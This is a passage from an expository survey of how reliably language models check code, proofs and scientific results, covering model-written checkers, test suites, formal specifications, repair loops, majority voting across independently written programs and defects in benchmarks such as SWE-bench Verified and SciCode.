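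| Task | Right accepted, average of 19 models | Wrong rejected, average | Right accepted, GPT-6 Astra | Wrong rejected, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the right functions (95 tasks) | 79.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% | 90.2% |
| Bringing about the right state, such as an exchanged order (80) | 27.7% | 85.2% | 31.0% | 98.1% |
| Repairing software (47) | 40.2% | 90.6% | 78.3% | 97.5% |

Checking a function call mostly means comparing names and values. For the second kind of task, the checker has to test whether the environment ends up in the right state, and the agent may have to carry out the task to find out what that state is. On a task about exchanging a purchase, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange when it worked in the Claude Code harness, and its checker judged all 17 solutions correctly. In the common harness, it relied on an exchange that it had never managed to carry out,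 and its checker rejected all nine correct solutions.

GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted only 7.4% of deceptive solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accepted only 0.8%. But a checker that rejects nearly everything will also accept few deceptive solutions. On the tasks about states, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted no deceptive solutions, but they accepted only 23.0% of the correct ones.

### Checkers that reject everything

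GPT-6 Astra's checkers rejected roughly a third of right solutions overall, but most of them accepted either all the right solutions to a task or none. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, 87.9–96.0% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong.

A checker that rejects everything has a true negative rate of 100%, which inflates the average. In one separate batch of 222 checkers from GPT-6 Astra, 75 rejected everything. The whole batch accepted 64.0% of right solutions and rejected 95.0% of wrong ones. Without those 75, the figures would be about 97% and 92%. The remaining checkers were therefore slightly more likely to pass a wrong solution than to fail a right one, the opposite of the pattern in the overall averages.

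A single correct solution would have exposed any of the 75 faulty checkers, but the agents had no solution known to be correct. They had to write their own test cases, which missed the problem. Yin and colleagues read the code and records of 16 faulty checkers and found that each included a condition the task did not require.

Eight of the checkers imposed an unnecessary condition and passed the agent's tests only because the correct solutions in those tests met it. One checker for a repair to Django, a Python web framework, rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although all four correct solutions changed such a file. The agent had tested the checker with a repair in a different file, `query.py`, and more tests in that file would not have revealed the mistake. Tests with wrong solutions don't reveal this kind of mistake either, because the checker rejects those solutions as expected,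 even if for a bad reason.

For the other eight, the agent never saw its checker accept anything. In one banking task, the checker's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query, so it rejected all nine correct solutions because they used that query. The agent had tried to test a correct solution of its own, but it had already used its 20 allowed runs in the environment. It acknowledged in its final message that this test was incomplete and submitted the checker anyway. In a shopping task, two checkers identified office items by keywords that didn't cover headphones.

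(The researchers chose these 16 to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each reason is.)

In the common harness, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score by only half a point, while the number of tasks on which it exceeded its 20 runs rose from 4 to 77 of 127. Changing the harness had larger effects, but in both directions. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 54.0 to 66.2, the best in the study, and OpenAI's Codex lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 52.9 to 26.2. The reasoning settings also differed between harnesses, so the harness may not be the only cause.

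These rates can't be applied to mathematics, where right answers are usually defined more precisely. But some of the 16 checkers accepted a value in only one format, and a checker for mathematics could easily make the same kind of mistake by accepting 1/2 and rejecting 0.5.

### Test suites

When the answer is itself a program, the checker is usually a set of tests, each with an input and the expected output. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked older open models to write 50 tests for each programming contest problem. Wrong expected outputs were a serious problem. Even after the researchers removed the invalid tests, the remaining ones often caught under 60% of the wrong programs that people had submitted to the contests, and they caught every known wrong program for fewer than 10% of the problems.

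A developer who already has a correct program can use it to calculate the expected outputs, so that the model only has to supply inputs. But large numbers of random inputs don't catch every error, because many of them test much the same thing. Ma and colleagues give a rough formula for this. If each test catches a given error with probability p, and the tests have an average correlation of ρ, then n tests are worth only about

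n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and together they catch the error with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, a hundred tests are worth about nine, and they catch the error 87% of the time. An unlimited number would reach only 89%.

The researchers did better by showing the model both correct and incorrect human programs, so that it could aim its tests at mistakes people make. These tests caught 90.6% of the wrong programs, and all of them for 32.6% of the problems. The second figure is much lower because each problem had about 37 wrong programs, and missing even one excluded the problem from that figure. This method can't be used on a new research problem because nobody has written any programs for it yet.

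Current models seem to write far fewer false tests, meaning tests that a correct program fails. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, such as one for booking rooms, and tests for them. A separate verifier with no memory of that work then wrote more tests from the specification, and in some versions of the experiment it also read the code. Depending on the version, 0.7–2.3% of the verifier's tests were false. Most of these required something the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded.

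The researchers first counted 323 invalid tests, but a bug in their software accounted for 282 of them. The software called every test function without arguments. Some of the verifier's tests needed arguments, so they crashed on every program, including the correct reference version, and the software recorded each crash as an ordinary failed test. The problem became visible when Claude, told that its code had failed, replied that the test functions were missing their arguments and left its code unchanged.

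Even a low rate of false tests can make a suite reject correct programs. If 0.7% of tests are false, a suite of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one, assuming false tests occur independently. In the version with the lowest rate of false tests, the full suite blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. After the researchers fixed their software, it still did so in 8.

The separate verifier was still useful. Claude's services were correct every time, so the researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults the tests would catch. Claude's own tests caught 85.1%, and those of a Claude verifier that read the specification before the code caught 95.4%. Claude had handled some subtle cases correctly without writing tests for them, so a later change that broke them would have passed its tests. With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the tests caught 85.1%, the same as Claude's own.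 That comparison involves only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that verifiers from another company are worse in general.

### Specifications that follow the code's mistakes

Instead of listing examples, a checker can state a condition that every right output must meet, called a post-condition. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, it could be:

```python
def post(result, a):
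    return result in a and all(result >= x for x in a)
```

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) explains two kinds of error using a program that checks whether `result` is the largest number in a list `a`. Without the condition `result in a`, the program would accept a wrong answer, such as 20 for [5, 2, 10]. If the model assumed that the result can't be negative and added `result >= 0`, the program would reject a correct answer, such as −2 for [−5, −2, −10].

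In one study, 24 models wrote post-conditions for 40 small programs from English descriptions, with ten attempts at each. The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. At least one model succeeded at least once on 39 of the 40 tasks. The exception was a program to find the string with the longest run of one repeated letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 came close, but their post-conditions also counted repeated digits, as many people's probably would have.

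It was hard to tell whether a post-condition was right. The researchers wrote tests by hand that exercised every branch of each program. Automatically generated tests later showed that 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 post-conditions that passed the handwritten tests were wrong.

A model that sees a program while writing its specification can copy the program's mistakes into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a description of a contest problem and a C program for it, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote a formal specification, and the researchers used a tool called Frama-C to try to prove that the program met it. If the program is wrong and the specification is faithful to the description, the proof should fail.

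Suppose the program should return the largest number in a list but returns the last one. The proof would still succeed if the specification repeats the program's mistake by requiring the last number, or if it is too weak and requires only that the result be in the list. Of 903 faulty programs, 33 passed with GPT-5.5's specifications, 69 with DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 83 with GPT-5.4 mini's. For each model, more than half of these specifications repeated the program's mistake (27 of 33 for GPT-5.5), and the rest were too weak.

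False acceptances were fairly rare, at 4–9% of faulty programs. But a failed proof was weak evidence of a faulty program. Only 25.2% of correct programs passed with GPT-5.5's specifications, because Frama-C often could not parse the specification or complete the proof. In one example, GPT-5.5's specification defined a shape step by step, as the problem did, while the program used the direct formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Both were right, but Frama-C couldn't prove that they agreed. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it put the same formula in the specification and the proof succeeded immediately. A program is easier to prove against a specification copied from it, but the proof is then less useful as a check.

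Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that the researchers classed as faithful (26.0% for GPT-5.5). That figure may be too low, because the automatic tests used to sort the specifications could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 valid ones. The sorting also agreed only moderately with human judgment (κ between 0.51 and 0.57). The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning.

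### Auditing scientific results

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) found that different checks can miss very different kinds of faults in small scientific reports. Dong made 74 correct sets, each with a report, the program, a log of its run and a file of results. Dong also made a faulty version of each set and compared three ways to find the faults.

One was a provenance check, in which a program compares every number in the report with its source. It flagged all 49 faulty sets in which the report, results and log did not match each other. It flagged none of the other 25 faulty sets, in which the same wrong number appeared in all three places, and none of the correct sets.

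Another was to have a model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read everything four times and work out the result itself. It flagged 23 of the 25 sets that the provenance check had missed, and its explanation of the fault was sound for 21 of them. In one case, it calculated from the code that a value had to be 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the 74 correct sets. Dong read all 12 and found that 8 of the objections were valid, for example because a label gave the wrong unit. The other 4 were the model's mistakes.

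The third was to run the program again and compare the output with the report. This missed only 4 of the 74 faults, all with values close to zero. The comparison used a standard NumPy function, which by default ignores differences below about 0.00000001:

```python
import numpy as np
print(np.allclose(2e-9, 2e-12))   # True
```

These numbers count as equal even though one is a thousand times the other. A developer could avoid this by setting the tolerance to suit the quantity. Rerunning the program seems the best of the three checks when it is possible, but it only shows whether the report matches the program. If the program is wrong, rerunning it will give the same wrong result.

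So Dong also tested whether GPT-5.6 Terra could find errors in the programs themselves, using steps from research problems. Its verdicts depended heavily on how the prompt described the task. When the prompt presented the whole research problem, the model flagged 87.7% of the wrong programs and 68.7% of the right ones in at least one of eight readings, partly because it rejected programs for solving only a single step. When the prompt asked about that step alone, the model flagged 72.8% of the same wrong programs and 36.0% of the same right ones. Among short general-purpose functions, it flagged only 30.0% of the wrong ones, whose errors had already escaped one set of tests, and 16.0% of the right ones.

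For tables of measurements, a fixed program and the model found different errors. The program, which Dong wrote from each table's documentation, flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The model never detected duplicated rows or a shuffled column, which can only be found by comparing many rows. But it detected that three atoms whose radii differ by up to 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres, an error that would occur if someone entered the average in ångströms.

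## Repairing code and comparing independent versions

A model can fix its code in a repair loop, rewriting it after each error message until a version runs or the model reaches a set number of attempts. This simple loop misses most semantic errors, such as the search that stopped at 39, because they produce no error message.

A model can make more errors visible by writing assertions, which are conditions that stop the program when they are false. This script solves √(x + 3) = x − 3 by squaring both sides, as before, but then tests each root in the original equation:

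```python
from sympy import symbols, solve, sqrt

x = symbols('x')
roots = solve(x + 3 - (x - 3)**2, x)
for r in roots:
    assert sqrt(r + 3) == r - 3, r   # AssertionError: 1
print(roots)
```

The script stops at the false root, and the error message includes the number 1, so the model has a good chance of fixing the mistake. The assertion turns a semantic error into an execution failure. This only works if the model asserts the right condition. For example, when counting the arrangements of the letters of NINE, both the wrong answer, 24, and the right one, 12, would pass an assertion that the answer is positive.

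### What repair fixes

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave the model more than error messages. Their system also showed it the program's result, asked it what was wrong, and let it rewrite the program up to four times. On the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2%. The researchers sorted the 363 programs that were wrong at first:

| What was wrong | Programs | Share of the 363 | Corrected |
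|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning | 281 | 77.4% | 26.7% |
| The output was implausible, such as a negative count | 61 | 16.8% | 57.4% |
| The syntax | 17 | 4.7% | 35.3% |
| The program crashed while running | 4 | 1.1% | 25.0% |

(The breakdown doesn't name the model, but its totals match those for gpt-3.5-turbo.)

Syntax errors and crashes made up 5.8% of the wrong programs, or 1.6% of all programs, so repairing every one of them would have raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The model corrected programs with implausible outputs at the highest rate, probably because the output itself showed that something was wrong. But 75 of the 117 programs it corrected had reasoning errors, because these were so common.

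During repair, the model also changed 41 correct programs (4.3% of them) into wrong ones, which cancelled about a third of the gain. When it revised only the wrong programs, which requires knowing the right answers, accuracy reached 83.9%.

Little of the gain came from running the code. When the model revised its programs without seeing their output, it still reached 77.0%. Output mattered more for the older text-davinci-003, whose accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.2% when it revised with the output and fell to 68.3% when it revised without it.

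Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues tested a repair loop on harder problems. Their SymCode system asks a model for a single SymPy script that includes assertions. An extended version sends any error, including a failed assertion, back to the model for a few more attempts. The table shows accuracy without and with this loop:

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64.4% → 68.8% | 31.2% → 36.8% | 25.0% → 31.7% |
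| GPT-5-nano | 90.8% → 91.4% | 76.8% → 80.0% | 61.7% → 65.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.4% → 93.2% | 35.2% → 38.4% | 18.3% → 21.6% |

The repair loop raised accuracy in all nine cases, though each gain on the 60 AIME problems was only two to four problems. Llama gained the most, but only 4 to 7 percentage points. Its first script failed on over 28% of problems, so repair led to a right answer for roughly one failed script in five.

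The types of error partly explain why the gains were not larger. Without the loop, misreading the problem caused 56.2% of GPT-5-nano's failures on AIME, and using the library wrongly caused 31.3%. The rest were mostly infinite loops and failed assertions. (These percentages are approximate, because they fit a count of 16 failures but the accuracy implies 23.) A script based on a misread problem usually runs, so it doesn't trigger a repair. A repair can also make code run by changing its meaning, as often happened with Lean statements.

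### When two programs agree

Comparing programs can expose errors that produce no message. These two lines both try to count the arrangements of the letters of NINE:

```python
from itertools import permutations
from math import factorial

print(factorial(len("NINE")))           # 24
print(len(set(permutations("NINE"))))   # 12
```

The results differ, so at least one is wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. The comparison reveals an error here because the two lines use different methods. If both had computed 4!, both would have returned 24.

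How much agreement proves depends on how often programs fail together. Suppose each of two programs is wrong with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

This follows from the definition of correlation, because P(both wrong) − p² is the covariance of the two failures and p(1 − p) is the variance of each. With p = 0.1, both programs are wrong 1% of the time if they fail independently and 5.5% of the time if ρ = 0.5. In the correlated case, when one program is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time.

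Some correlation is almost unavoidable because some problems are harder than others. Suppose two programs are always right on half of the problems and are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, on the other half. Each is wrong 10% of the time overall, but both are wrong 2% of the time instead of the 1% expected if their errors were uncorrelated overall, which gives ρ ≈ 0.11.

Two programs can also both be wrong without agreeing. If one returns 24 and the other 18, the comparison still reveals a problem. Let B be the probability that both are wrong, and s the probability that two wrong programs give the same answer. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is then

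sB / (1 − 2p + B + sB).

Suppose two programs each have a 10% chance of being wrong (p = 0.1), and two wrong programs give the same answer half the time (s = 0.5). When the programs agree, the chance that their answer is wrong is 0.6% if their failures are independent and 3.1% if the correlation between failures is ρ = 0.5. On a true-or-false question, two wrong programs always agree, so s = 1 and the second figure rises to 6.0%.

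Models answering questions without code often make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, and more accurate models agreed more often. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), this happened 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Programs that return a number probably share wrong answers less often, because many more wrong answers are possible.

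### The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a Pascal program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 initial tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

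Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 models in five harnesses. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts in total. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. Most of the other 21 failed in obvious ways, with 12 producing no usable program and 5 crashing immediately. The remaining 4 gave a wrong output.

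On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because about three quarters of the expected 115 come from one program that failed 10,469 times and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 3 expected.

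Programs written by different models or in different languages often failed in the same way. Of the 210 possible pairs of faulty programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs were in different languages.

The researchers then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
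| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56.3% | 68.5% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting clearly helped, but less than the averages suggest. The one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average of 387 failures, which would be about 173 without it. Voting is very good at removing a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but it can't remove one that two of them share.

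The most common shared mistake involved two of the program's 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 is large enough. If the limit is 2.2, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

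Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis only partly supports this. The circle mistake seems to be an ordinary error in geometry. They describe a real ambiguity in two other conditions, where the specification doesn't specify which of two angles to measure. Both choices give the same result in exact arithmetic, but programs are required to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so the results can differ close to the limit. Other faults were plain mistakes, such as measuring the distance to a line segment instead of to the whole line.

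None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex harness failed on any of the million inputs. Any one of them would therefore have done better than the average vote, but a developer without a reference program could not have known this.

### Which kinds of variety help

A much larger experiment shows which differences between programs make voting more useful. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They used three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination of model, problem, language and prompt produced about 200,000 programs. The models were mostly small or old, though they included GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2.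 The researchers also removed very easy and very hard problems, so the results don't give general error rates.

They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had used initial tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they would share 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 failures on average by chance. Sharing all 3 is 3 standard deviations above that average.

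On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, compared with 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. For ordinary inputs, the average pair's shared failures were 2.04 standard deviations above chance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 if all ten ordinary tests for each problem counted. Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, and the calculation ignores those differences within each group of tests.

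Majority voting raised the share of problems solved from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. (Only about 68% of the remaining programs passed every test, so the 88% may exclude edge cases.) This was less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The table shows what share of that possible gain groups of three achieved:

| Feature | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
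|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and varying the prompt hardly helped, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Larger groups of programs from the same model did no better, achieving 24% of the possible gain with five programs. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and groups drawn from these two achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five.

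But no pair of models beat the best single model. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini solved 97% of the problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. A developer who knows which model is best may get better results by using it alone, at least if the final answer comes from a simple vote.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs that fail different tests can have the same fault. In one problem, a program has to determine how values in a grid are connected. The 34 faulty programs they examined for this problem had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of looking at where the values were.

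### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

A developer usually has no reference program and can only see whether programs agree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, work out what can be learned from this. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently give different outputs on a random input. If E is the probability that one program's output is wrong and I is the incoherence, then

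I ≤ 2E.

If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed 2E, where E is the probability that a single output is wrong. So if a model's programs disagree 20% of the time, its outputs must be wrong at least 10% of the time. This assumes that each input has only one right output, because two correct programs can disagree when a task accepts several.

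The inequality gives no upper limit on the error. If a model always computes 4! to count the distinct arrangements of the letters in NINE, its incoherence is 0 and its error is 100%. Even after 299 random comparisons without a disagreement, when a developer can be 95% confident that the incoherence is at most 1%, the programs could still all be wrong.

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They generated ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 automatically generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often those programs were wrong.

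| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all tasks | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Average error, tasks with no disagreement | 18.7% | 4.7% |

Agreement was therefore some evidence that the programs were right, but on MBPP nearly one in five of the outputs they agreed on was still wrong. Some of these errors may not be real, because a task description can be ambiguous or the reference program faulty.

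With GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement between two programs revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, while disagreement among ten revealed 72% and among fifty 81%. Making the model's choices more random raised the detection rate from 54% at the lowest setting to 81% at the highest, although more randomness may also have caused more errors that were easy to detect. Increasing the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the rate only from 68% to 74%.

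A system can also give no answer when too few of its programs produce the same outputs. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) generated 100 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude 3 Haiku. They ran them on inputs that GPT-4o wrote and grouped the programs whose outputs matched on every input. The system returned a program from the largest group if that group was big enough, and otherwise gave no answer.

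This reduced the error rate from about 65% to 2%, but the system answered only 36.8% of the problems, even after the researchers excluded those with several right answers. With a stricter threshold, the system made no errors but answered only 15.6%. The researchers chose both thresholds using the right answers to the same problems, so the error rate on new problems could be higher.

Most of the remaining mistakes, such as overlooking a condition or choosing an unsuitable algorithm, appeared in many programs. On HumanEval, where the researchers used only GPT-4o, four wrong programs passed the threshold, all because of misreadings of the task. After the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each description, GPT-4o's programs agreed on the right solution every time. Generating more programs from the original descriptions would probably have repeated the same misreadings.

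## Errors in the benchmarks themselves

A benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a way to grade the answers) can add errors to a model's measured error rate or hide real ones. Adding one sentence per task was enough to fix GPT-4o's four wrong HumanEval programs, so the task descriptions probably contributed to the errors.

For example, Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer gives (2, 1), (3, 1) and the same pairs reversed. A short search finds more:

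```python
print([(m, n) for m in range(2, 50) for n in range(1, m)
       if (m*m + n*n) % (m*n - 1) == 0])
# [(2, 1), (3, 1), (9, 2), (14, 3), (43, 9)]
```

GPT-5 answered with the condition m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), which covers every pair. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge, GPT-5 mini, marked this answer wrong because it had instructions to treat the reference as correct.

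Different defects bias the error rate in different directions:

| Defect | Usual effect on the measured error rate | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | Too high | Too low for a model that makes the same mistake |
| Test too strict | Too high | |
| Test too weak | Too low | |
| Ambiguous task | Too high, because some models choose a reading that the grader rejects | Little effect on a model that saw the expected solution in training |

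Take e, f and m as for the judge of Lean translations: the share of answers that are really wrong, the share of right answers rejected, and the share of wrong answers accepted. The measured error rate is then

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f.

The two biases can cancel. If e is 20%, f is 10% and m is 40%, the measured rate is 12% + 8% = 20%, which is correct, even though the benchmark misjudges 16% of the answers.

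The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real Python projects, reject some correct repairs and accept some wrong ones. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. In one task, the description mentions only one bug in SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, but the tests also require fixes to two others. Three experts had checked every task before the set came out in 2024. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stricter tests and reports that 19.78% of the repairs that had passed the original tests were wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were at first tied to details of the reference repair and so could reject correct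 repairs, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

### SciCode-Verified

SciCode tests whether models can write research-level programs, mostly in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each problem is a chain of smaller programs, and a model solves it only if every program passes. By mid-2026, the best models had all stalled at passing about 60% of the smaller programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5.

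Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, audited all 65 test problems. For each one, an expert ran the reference solution against its own tests, checked the science and corrected any defects. A second expert then tried to reproduce each defect and to refute the correction. They dropped one problem because its description did not determine a single answer, and they found 262 defects in the other 64:

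| Effect of the defect | Detecting it takes physics or mathematics | Surface error, such as lost text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct solutions | 150 | 42 | 192 |
| Test too weak | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Neither | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| Total | 177 | 85 | 262 |

The 192 defects that cause correct solutions to fail affect 155 of the 287 smaller programs (54%). They affect a larger share of the full problems, 58 of 64 (91%), because one faulty test is enough to fail a whole problem. The most common type, with 77 cases, was a convention that the description didn't specify, such as whether to count from 0 or 1.

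One defect was a sign error in Problem 22, which uses a formula to calculate how the description of a wave changes when the coordinates rotate. The formula had −2 where it needed +2. A rotation can't make the wave stronger or weaker, so the matrix of coefficients has to preserve lengths, but the matrix from this formula did not. The stored answers came from the same formula, so every physically correct program failed.

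Another problem described the weighted Jacobi method, which solves equations by improving a guess step by step, with a weight ω that controls the size of each change. The description left out a term. Its effect is easy to see with the single equation 2x = 6 and ω = 2/3:

```python
w = 2/3
x = y = 0.0
for step in range(50):
    x = w * 6 / 2                  # as described
    y = (1 - w) * y + w * 6 / 2    # corrected
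print(round(x, 6), round(y, 6))    # 2.0 3.0
```

When Hu and colleagues regraded old programs with the corrected answers, at least one program that had previously passed this step now failed it, presumably because it had followed the faulty description.

A problem about how a semiconductor absorbs light had a weak test. Two of the test's three expected results were 0 and the third was around 10⁻²⁷. The comparison ignored differences below about 10⁻⁸, so a program consisting of `return 0` passed. The researchers' log lists this defect among those that reject correct solutions, so the count of 8 weak tests is probably too low.

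Some failures came from the software used for grading. Every step of problem 80 imports a plotting library that the older of two grading environments lacked, so any program for that problem would have crashed there. Each of four models had 7 to 9 programs, out of 287, that failed in the older environment but passed in the newer one. A researcher counting execution failures could easily have blamed the models for these crashes.

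Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions of the same 64 problems. These are six of them:

| Model | Smaller programs, original | Smaller programs, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
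| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate on the smaller programs fell from 41.8% to 1.7%. Kimi K3 dropped from first to tenth in the ranking for these programs, although most of the scores come from a single run and many are close together.

The corrected descriptions contain more information, which may have made the problems easier. Regrading the old programs unchanged measures how much of the improvement came from corrected grading alone. For GPT-5.5, the number that passed rose from 160 to 200 with regrading, and to 273 when the model wrote new programs from the corrected descriptions. Corrected grading therefore accounts for 35% of its gain, and for 20–27% of the gain of the three other models with a full comparison. The rest comes from clearer descriptions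 and chance differences between attempts.

Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a well-posed problem needs. This seems right for conventions that nobody could guess, but some of the 192 defects probably did little harm. One description was missing the digits of Planck's constant, which any of these models should know. GPT-5.5 passed 160 programs on the original benchmark although only 132 were free of defects, so it passed at least 28 that had them. The researchers did all the reviewing themselves, and an outside audit might judge some of the defects differently.

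Models still make real mistakes on the corrected benchmark. Each problem comes with optional background written by an expert, and GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of the problems with it but only 65.6% without it. In one problem, three models used the textbook version of an equation instead of the unusual version given in the task. Similarly, models writing constraints for OR-Tools sometimes encoded a famous problem instead of the one they were given.

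### False and empty theorems in Lean benchmarks

Lean benchmarks can contain such errors too. Lean checks every proof, but only against the statement in the file, which may be false or too easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F (488 problems), ProofNet (371), FormalMath (5,560), CombiBench (100) and ProverBench (325). It covered 13 released versions of them, with about 10,000 problems in total, many of which appear in more than one version.

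Some programs search the statements in a benchmark for known sources of error. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. When one of these programs finds a subtraction a − b, it tries to prove from the theorem's conditions that b is at most a, and flags the statement if it can't. Other programs look for counterexamples, or for conditions that contradict each other.

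The programs raised 4,833 flags, but most mark only a possible problem. The researchers count 398 as proven defects. Of these, 79 were counterexamples, which show that a theorem is false, and 55 of those came from the full version of FormalMath (about 1% of its problems). Another 199 were axioms in ProverBench, which are statements that a file assumes without proof. An axiom need not be false, but a model can cite it instead of proving anything. Others were theorems whose conditions contradict each other, which makes the theorems trivially true. Because the benchmark versions overlap, these totals are not error rates.

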